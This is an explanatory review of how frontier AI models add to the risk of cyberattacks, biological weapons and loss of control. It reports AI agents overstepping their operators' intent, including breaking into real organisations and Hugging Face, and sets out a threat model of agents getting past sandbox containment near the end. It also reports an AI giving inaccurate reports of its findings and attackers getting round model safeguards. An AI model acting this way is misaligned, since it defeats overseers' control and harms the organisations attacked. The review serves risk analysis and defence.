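In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported finding login details that didn't work or secrets that were actually public, so the attackers had to check its results.

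If AI does 80% to 90% of the work, the same people could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks. This assumes the percentage refers to hours of human effort. If it refers to the number of actions, the saving could be much smaller, because choosing targets and checking results may take people longer than the routine steps they handed over. The 80% to 90% figure is also Anthropic's own estimate.

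The attackers mostly used ordinary, freely available security tools, which Claude operated for them. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI lets skilled attackers do more, but not that it lets them do anything new.

### More attacks from each attacker

Later cases fit the same pattern. According to ITPro, the security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a group with links to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, or about 18 organisations a day. The figure is of limited use because CrowdStrike's count doesn't separate successful attacks from failed ones, and there is no figure for the group's pace before it had agents.

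AI can also help one person attack many targets. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Both are commercial models with safeguards, which evidently didn't stop him. Researchers at OALABS learned his methods from a copy of his working files that he had left on a machine he used to launch attacks.

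Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes another case in which the attackers left their software on a device that Sophos could examine. Investigators usually can't see whether an attacker had help from AI, so Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can prove. The best-documented cases may also over-represent careless attackers, because careful ones don't leave their files behind.

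### Attack frameworks since September 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors have reported attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects a model to ordinary hacking tools. The model plans a step, reads the result and adapts its next attempt. These frameworks began as legitimate tools for security testers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Attackers run them with cheap open-weight models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

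The best-known framework of this kind is Artex, which was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The security company Infrawatch has counted 8,105 machines running such frameworks, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the frameworks give them no ability a typical attacker lacked. They look for default passwords, leaked credentials, badly configured systems and the like. The frameworks make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, because an agent searches exhaustively, learns from a failure immediately and costs little to run on many targets at once.

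Persistence can matter as much as skill. Suppose a company has left an access key in one of 1,000 places, and a human attacker checks 50 of them before moving to another target. The attacker has a 5% chance of finding the key. An AI agent that checks all 1,000 will find the key, even if it is no better than the person at recognising one.

### More people able to attack

There is less evidence that AI has turned beginners into successful attackers. RAND's agents solved puzzles that people with chatbots had almost never solved, so a beginner who runs an agent may no longer need most of the skills those puzzles test. But the puzzles had no defenders, and a beginner would still have to choose a target, avoid being caught and make use of any access they gained.

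Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they get models and tools to work together, rather than in technical skill. The law firm Mishcon de Reya advises that attackers an organisation would once have dismissed as low risk may now be a bigger threat.

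This is plausible, but Anthropic's sample includes only people it caught, and banning an account doesn't show that its user carried out a successful attack. Orchestration is also a skill, although people may be able to learn it faster than exploit writing.

Criminals also sell access to models without safeguards. A post on the blogging site DEV Community cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks on one such service, which costs $50 a month. Almost anyone can afford that, but the price doesn't show how many buyers break into anything. To find out whether AI is creating new attackers, investigators would have to identify more of the people behind successful attacks and establish what they could do before they used AI.

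### Attacks that nobody could mount before

None of these cases involved an attack beyond the ability of a skilled human team. The closest may be malware that used a language model to generate its attack commands. Ukrainian authorities linked it to the Russian group APT28. The design was unusual, but people can write such commands themselves.

Models have found flaws that experts had missed, and the Astra models invented new techniques to take over a simulated network. Investigators haven't seen similar abilities in real attacks, for several possible reasons. Developers restrict the most capable models, and attackers can often get what they want with an old password. An attack that uses an unknown flaw may also go unnoticed for a long time. Real attackers also have to break in and evade a security team, which Zero Energy didn't test. The lack of observed cases is therefore only weak evidence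 that such attacks will remain rare once less restricted models reach the same level.

### What the UK's figures can show

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks between September 2025 and August 2026. It had to support the victims in 337 cases, or 18%, and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. The figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and they end just before the rise in attacks that use AI frameworks.

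These figures are hard to compare with those from earlier years. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* gives 204 nationally significant incidents for the year to August 2025, more than double the number the year before. Going from 204 to 80 would be a 61% fall. But The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told the agency's 2026 conference that the rate had held fairly steady at four a week, or about 208 a year. The 80 and the four a week can't both count the same thing over the same year. The apparent fall may come from a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents, so it isn't good evidence that serious attacks have become rarer.

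The NCSC has been cautious in its forecasts. In 2025 it judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. Its observations since September fit that forecast. It now considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment to release it.

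#### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 27 November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, said that some of its online services were disrupted. It later confirmed that a cyber attack had caused the disruption. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee three days later that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack.

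That attribution is provisional. The government hasn't said who was responsible or which AI tools they used, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating its assessment as a completed forensic finding. Payments continued, and the DWP said it had no evidence so far that customers' data had been lost. But many claimants still couldn't use the online services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If investigators confirm that the attackers used AI, they will still need to find out what it contributed. Finding that an agent tried leaked passwords faster than a person could would be very different from finding that it discovered an unknown flaw.

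### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Developers can't monitor or withdraw open-weight models, so defenders have roughly as long to prepare as these models take to catch up with the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026.

AISI calculated the lag by finding the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matched, then counting the months between their releases. It used 70 of its capture-the-flag and similar tasks, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the individual tasks, but on the simulated network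 it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier.

The estimate is less certain for the hardest work, because only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If that jump needed something difficult to copy, the lag could grow. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

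Open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If they didn't care which organisation they broke into, V4-Pro would give more successes for the money if its success rate was more than 1/71 of Opus 4.5's. A weaker model can therefore be the better choice for indiscriminate attacks, but not for attacking one well-protected target.

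The NCSC forecasts that open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra during 2027, assuming a lag of four to six months, Help Net Security reports. Astra came out in September 2026, so AISI's full range for the lag would put the date between January and April 2027.

States could benefit without developing their own frontier model. The NCSC has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models for their intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Lawfare's account suggests that open-weight models so far mainly speed up expert users, who can't simply tell a model to run a whole campaign. An open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra might make that possible.

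### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates the hacking risk of its models under its Preparedness Framework, which specifies what safeguards different abilities require. The framework has two levels, and a model can reach either one in two ways.

| Level | First way to reach it | Second way to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations |
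| Critical | Finds zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and writes working exploits for them, without human help | Invents and carries out new kinds of complete attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal |

A High rating mainly concerns scale, because a model at that level reduces the need for skilled labour. A Critical rating is closer to describing attacks that few or no people could carry out. Models at both levels need safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development, when a theft or an accident could already cause harm.

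OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High, according to SiliconANGLE. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, based on test results and expert assessments. By the release in September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Alex Goryachev, who writes about technology, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor. Astra also found two zero-days during OpenAI's tests.

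Two zero-days are far fewer than the "many" that the first route to Critical requires. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also reports mixed results from outside tests on real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, Elite. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's grades don't closely match what is difficult for a model.

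The second route fits Astra better because it worked out new techniques on Zero Energy, although it started inside that network. AISI's result came after OpenAI's decision, so it can't have been the reason for the rating.

### Giving defenders access first

Developers try to give defenders a head start through trusted-access programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which offer approved users abilities that the public version restricts. OpenAI requires an extra security review for broader access to GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities, TRT Haber reports. Goryachev writes that GPT-6 Astra was off for business customers until an administrator enabled it. Trusted-access programmes let companies repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model, but they can leave out small companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software. Attackers also have reason to steal approved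 accounts. In one 2026 attack that Sophos describes, the attackers targeted databases that held customers' access keys for AI models.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have some advantages. They can give a model their source code, let it test a running system and take as long as they like, without having to hide. When a software company fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected against anyone who later discovers that flaw. The UK government's Project Dromos has used frontier models to search government code and found hundreds of potential issues in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

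Slow repair is the main reason to expect attackers to gain more at first. After a model finds a flaw, people have to check it, write a fix, test that the fix breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them which part of the program was faulty.

Attackers can act on such information quickly. Sophos reports that they exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a product that controls mobile devices' access to company systems, within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration. They exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI models, within 36 hours. These two cases may not be typical, and Sophos couldn't necessarily tell whether AI was the reason for the speed.

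Suppose organisations fix half of their remaining vulnerable machines every week. After 24 hours, 91% would still be vulnerable, and after 36 hours, 86%. If they fixed half every 12 hours instead, 25% would still be vulnerable after 24 hours and 12.5% after 36. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the NCSC now asks for fixes within hours. If an organisation takes weeks to fix flaws, finding them faster may just give it a longer list of known problems.

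Other figures suggest that software flaws are becoming more important to attackers. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before, according to a report by the telecoms company Verizon cited by Mishcon de Reya. Flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as a starting point. AI may be part of the reason, but the percentage would also rise if companies got better at protecting passwords.

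Old systems make the problem worse. Energy companies, for example, still run equipment that wasn't designed to connect to the internet, and some of it can't be updated. A model that finds a flaw in equipment that can't be updated helps an attacker more than the owner, who may only be able to isolate or replace the equipment.

David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker's agent can try again after a wrong guess, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. This is a good reason for defenders to automate more slowly, even when they have the better model.

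But organisations can do a lot to counter attackers' new advantages. The NCSC says standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Agents' exhaustive searches are noisy and, for now, easy to detect, though future frameworks may be quieter. The NCSC recommends limiting how many requests one account can make, which slows agents down. It also suggests leaving decoys, such as fake credentials, where no legitimate user would look. An agent that checks everything is more likely to touch one than a person who checks only a few promising places.

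Whether attackers or defenders gain therefore depends a lot on the organisation. A company that knows which of its systems are online, installs fixes within hours and watches its network could become safer as models find more of its flaws. A hospital with old equipment and a small IT team could fall further behind even with the same model. The NCSC sees this gap widening, and Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap". The government has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national system of automated defence and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses across the economy. Much of that work will still be unfinished if open-weight models match Astra early in 2027.

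## What expert-level biology scores mean for the risk of biological weapons

Questions like those on the VCT cover only part of the work of making a biological weapon, so a model can outscore virologists on them and still leave most of the work as hard as before. A single attempt might take months and would require materials, equipment and several kinds of skill, whereas a hacker who fails to break into one company can try another within minutes. The added risk depends on which parts of the work the model makes easier, and for whom.

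### How much good advice can add

Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 50% chance of success. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Two steps depend on knowledge and the other three on hands-on work. If a model raises the two knowledge steps to 90%, the total becomes 0.9² × 0.5³, or about 10%. Perfect advice would raise those two steps to 100% and the total to 12.5%, four times the original chance. The model can't raise the total further, however high it scores on tests, because each hands-on step still fails half the time.

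This ceiling depends on several assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing one of them when the model's advice on the two knowledge steps is perfect.

| Version of the example | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.1% | 12.5% | 4 times |
| Two tries at every step | 24% | 42% | 1.8 times |
| Model also raises hands-on steps to 70% | 3.1% | 34% | 11 times |
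| Knowledge steps start at 10% each | 0.13% | 12.5% | 100 times |
| Half of people can do every step, half can do none | 50% | 50% | None |

Retries make success much more likely but leave less for the model to add, since people can correct some mistakes without it. Help with hands-on work matters more because a model that can diagnose a failed experiment improves the steps that limit the chance of success. The VCT is meant to measure this ability. The last row shows what can happen when the steps aren't independent. If the people who lack knowledge also lack laboratory skill, perfect advice on the knowledge steps helps nobody.

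The calculation also leaves out how many people try. A model could raise the risk without improving anyone's chance of success if it led more people to think an attempt was worthwhile.

### Novices, trained biologists and state programmes

People start with different chances of success. These numbers are also invented, and are again based on perfect advice on two knowledge steps and no help with the other three.

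| Who | Each knowledge step | Each hands-on step | Chance without the model | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Trained biologist | 50% | 70% | 9% | 34% |
| State programme | 90% | 90% | 59% | 73% |

The novice's chance rises 100-fold but is still only one in a thousand. The biologist gains the most in percentage points, because she can act on good advice. The state programme gains less, since it already employs people who know most of what the model knows.

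Novices lack knowledge, practice and the judgement to notice a bad answer. In the 2025 laboratory trial, models didn't significantly help them complete the core tasks. But there are far more novices than biologists, so even a small improvement in their chances could matter.

Trained biologists can do laboratory work but know little about some neighbouring fields, and models seem to fill that gap well. For its September 2026 system card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated its crop-disease exercise with five teams. Two teams included a plant-disease specialist, and the other three included a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists noticed things that the model missed, such as a conflict between several resistance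 genes. These results are only suggestive because there were so few teams.

The same system card reports that Anthropic's STEM fellows, who have backgrounds in science and technology but less relevant training than the experts, tried to plan the design of a dangerous agent with the model's help. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible, while experts who had worked with the model rated their own scenarios largely feasible. The experts were judging their own work, but the difference fits the idea that a model helps most when its user already knows a lot.

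State programmes have money, laboratories and staff, but they may still lack someone who can solve a particular problem if only a few people in the world know how. They can't always hire one of those people, so a model that could replace such an expert would remove an obstacle. States also need companies' public products less, because they can adapt open-weight models or train their own.

### The sceptical case

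*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues) reviewed the evidence at the end of 2024 and concluded that it didn't support the popular fears. The paper argued that information is only an early part of the chain from a person's intention to the release of a biological agent, and that nobody had shown that easier access to information made the later parts more likely to succeed. It cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

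They also found the experiments weak. In one, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But the experiment had no control group using only the internet. Studies by RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, did include such a group, and neither found that models made a statistically significant difference.

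Peppin and colleagues were also unimpressed by biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. These tools learn patterns but contain little physics or chemistry, and the data they need is expensive and scattered. A table in the review, adapted from a 2018 report by the US National Academies, rates the barrier to creating new pathogens as "high" because the work requires well-resourced teams with expertise in several technologies. Even state programmes found it difficult to give a disease the properties they wanted.

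Newer evidence weakens part of this case. The reviewed studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Since then, novices with models have outscored experts on several computer-based tests, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models add little beyond what the internet offers. Design tools have also improved, as the working bacteriophage genomes show. But the argument about the rest of the chain still holds, and the laboratory trial supports it. Peppin and colleagues called biological harm from AI a future risk and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible, so they disagree with the more worried researchers less sharply than their title suggests.

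AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* uses the VCT results to argue the opposite. It accepts that high barriers have kept misuse unlikely, but argues that publicly available models could now turn amateurs into capable attackers. The weak point is the inference from a model's score to what an amateur can do with its help. The 2025 laboratory trial failed to confirm that inference, though newer models might do better.

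*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a long review by Turner (2026), also examines what evaluations of biological ability measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years.

### An estimate for lone attackers

Peppin and colleagues asked researchers to analyse the whole chain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for one kind of attacker, an individual or very small group trying to start an epidemic with a virus. Righetti multiplies six numbers: how many people have a given background, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would avoid being stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

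Righetti compares today's risk with the risk in a future where models pass two tests. The first is that, in a randomised trial, they enable an additional 10% of people with STEM degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is that they help people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory.

| Background | Could make a virus, today | Could make a virus, with such models | Would try each year, per million | Change in the group's risk |
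|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 20% | 40% | 0.3, unchanged | 2 times |
| STEM degree | 1% | 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 22 times |
| Others | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 | 20 times |

The last column follows from the others because the remaining factors don't change. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, about sevenfold. It rises by a much smaller factor than the risk from the two larger groups because, on these figures, biologists account for most of the risk today. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

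These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for today's risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, and the upper end exceeds the central estimate for the more dangerous future. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central figures, 0.1% and 0.6%. The shares of people who would attempt an attack are especially hard to check because such attacks have been rare. The estimates also leave out attacks by states and assume that nobody adds further safeguards.

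Nobody has shown that models meet Righetti's first condition. The 2025 trial found no significant benefit, even though its participants had equipment and materials that a lone attacker would have to find.

### Forecasts by experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT by early 2026. A constant annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, and one of 1.5% to about 14%.

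Most of the experts surveyed expected models to reach that level after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it already matched a group of top virologists. The experts gave their 1.5% estimate of the risk before they knew how models would reach that level, so it doesn't show what they would estimate now. Some may have imagined that a model able to beat a team of virologists could also do many things that o3 couldn't.

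A later survey by the same institute gives some reason to doubt the higher figure. Parry and colleagues questioned 77 people after o3's VCT results were public, and their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the later one had different respondents and its question also covered outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. Respondents to the later survey also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

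Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what people would think if a future trial found that 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without.

| Source | Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
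| Forecasting Research Institute | Baseline | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Models match a top team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Half of non-experts can make influenza with AI | 1.25% |
| Parry and colleagues | After the laboratory trial | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues | A future trial finds a fivefold improvement | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Lone attackers only, today | 0.15% |
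| Righetti | Lone attackers only, with much more capable models | 1.0% |

Forecasters thought that a fivefold improvement in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, as one would expect if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. These estimates are still opinions about an event with almost no precedent, and the same experts were wrong by years about how fast models would improve.

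### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before such questions are settled. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-resourced team with such a model could complete the whole project without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

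For CB-1, Anthropic looks at the VCT, long virology tasks done by agents, and some other tests. It considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the virologists' average, which models passed long ago. Mythos 5.1 also scored 81% and 87% on two long tasks, where Anthropic considers 80% notable. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model has crossed CB-1, but it treats its recent models as if they had. It took a similar approach in 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

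CB-2 is harder to test, and the automated results conflict with the final verdict. In one task, models studied measurements of RNA sequences and designed new ones. Since 2018, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them overall, and one of its eight attempts at predicting the measurements beat the top human score.

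Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold, mainly because of weaknesses people noticed when working with it. Its answers rarely contained new ideas and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It built on weak plans without challenging them and sometimes misreported the findings of published research. Biologists gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and no expert has given any Anthropic model the top rating, which corresponds to a world-leading specialist.

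These are sensible reasons, since a team that relied on the model in place of a specialist could follow its mistakes for months. But the weaknesses have no numerical cut-off, so outsiders can't tell how much a model would have to improve before Anthropic changed its verdict. MCNAIR also notes that the decision depends heavily on tests with people. Most of those tests used a version of the model without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were more pronounced than the final version's.

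Automated tests alone may not be enough to measure a model's ability in biology. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on these tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic did not test Opus 5 in trials with people, but judged from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in biology.

#### Significant help without crossing CB-2

In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. A model can help attackers without crossing CB-2 by saving a skilled team months of reading and planning, even if the team still needs a leading specialist to succeed. CB-2 marks the point at which the team no longer needs that specialist, so harm could become more likely well before a model reaches it.

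Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the wording of its threshold from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to the current test of replacing world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but under the older wording it would have been harder to argue that a model giving significant help to well-resourced attackers was below the threshold.

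The verdict matters less in practice because Anthropic has added safeguards anyway, restricting a wider range of biology questions on Mythos 5 and 5.1 than on earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports the same judgement (CB-1 but not CB-2) and the same expanded safeguards as for Fable 5 and 5.1.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology

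OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the levels High and Critical for biology and chemistry, as it does for hacking. A model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process of engineering one without human help. High is close to CB-1. Critical overlaps with CB-2 but also covers automation, which would bypass the hands-on steps that limit a model's effect today.

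OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution and without definite evidence that the model would help novices. The Critical rating OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra in 2026 was for hacking, and Astra scored below OpenAI's level of concern on the protein prediction test.

Open-weight models need a different kind of test, because users can remove the safeguards. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser and extra expert data. The model passed the expert baseline on some tests but fell short at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add minimal risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

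That conclusion compares one model with others already available, so we can infer little from it about the total risk. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, it would end 63% higher, even though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

### What has happened so far

No publicly documented biological attack appears to have been attributed to help from an AI model. This is only somewhat reassuring, because even if the annual risk of such an epidemic were 1.5%, there would be a 96% chance of going three years without one. A period that short can't show whether the risk is closer to 1.5% or 0.3%.

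The nearest evidence comes from five cases Anthropic described in September 2026, in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Anthropic banned their accounts but said it couldn't claim that they intended harm. In one case, a scientist was preparing a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. Such research can also help develop vaccines (The Indian Express, *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*).

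All five cases involved trained people, who are best able to act on a model's advice. But Anthropic can report only the cases it notices, and scientists with detailed projects may be easier to notice than novices with vague questions. None of the five involved its Fable or Mythos models. According to The Indian Express, the company considers the older models too weak to have given a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous research.

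### Safeguards and DNA orders

Safeguards that block some of a model's advice also block legitimate work. Turner tried to have AI agents check the facts in his biosecurity review, but nearly every model he used refused at some point, and he finished the job by hand. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed the safeguards in August so that Fable 5 blocks about 85% fewer biology requests, though it still bars dual-use work such as virology.

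Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). When it blocks a request, the older Opus 5 answers instead. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with fewer restrictions, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that only selected organisations can use it. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

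Safeguards also reduce risk only when they are switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). This shows that a developer can overlook a large gap in protections it describes as essential, but not that any contractor misused a model.

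Other protections don't depend on the model. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They put it at 0.4% if governments also required this screening and AI companies protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards. On those figures, the two measures together would remove about 89% of the added risk.

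That scenario also required frontier models to be closed. Open-weight models now match frontier models within months, at least in hacking, so this part of the forecast may be too optimistic. Models might also help people evade DNA screening. In a test of whether a model could design DNA that would pass screening and still work, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the test predicts what would work in a laboratory and plans to stop using it.

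DNA screening has a clear advantage over safeguards on models in that it applies to every customer, whichever model they used, even one its developer can no longer control. It would do much less against a state that can make its own DNA.

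## What these abilities add to the risk of losing control of AI

Unlike misuse, loss of control doesn't require a person who wants to do harm. OpenAI accepts that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm without a malicious user if it were misaligned, meaning that it acted in ways its developer didn't intend. In 2026, AI agents got into the systems of several real organisations, although their operators hadn't meant them to.

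### The argument step by step

Developers keep control of AI agents largely through ordinary computer security. They run each agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, and limit the networks and accounts it can use. They also record its actions, so that they can notice a problem, stop the agent and retrain the model. The argument for concern has four steps:

1. Operators depend on computer security to contain an AI system and correct it.
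2. A system that is better at hacking than the people who defend these controls makes them less dependable.
3. The system must also have a reason to act against its instructions, even if it is only trying to finish a task.
4. It must then persist for long enough, and reach enough machines, money or people, to cause harm before its operators can stop it.

The takeover of Zero Energy supports the claim that skilled models weaken containment, although nobody was defending that network. OpenAI has more direct evidence from its own training environments. After removing many of their outside connections, it had agents attack the remaining services. The agents found flaws in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

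However, operators who notice the problem in time can disconnect a machine or switch it off. This requires no special skill, even if the model is a better hacker than they are.

Tests of hacking ability can't show whether a model will act against its instructions. A simple formula separates the two questions:

chance of harm in one run = chance of overstepping × chance of getting past the controls × chance of doing harm before anyone stops it

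Suppose an agent oversteps once in 1,000 runs, gets past the controls in 10% of those cases, and does harm in 10% of the cases where it gets past them. It then does harm in one run in 100,000. If better hacking skills let it get past the controls every time, it does harm in one run in 10,000. Over 20,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful run rises from 18% to 86%. These numbers are invented, but large developers do run agents on this scale.

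The agent's skill adds to this risk only if the agent sometimes oversteps, and it is hard to prove that an agent never does. A developer that sees no overstepping in 300 tests still can't rule out that it happens about 1% of the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to each other. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the control of AI systems.

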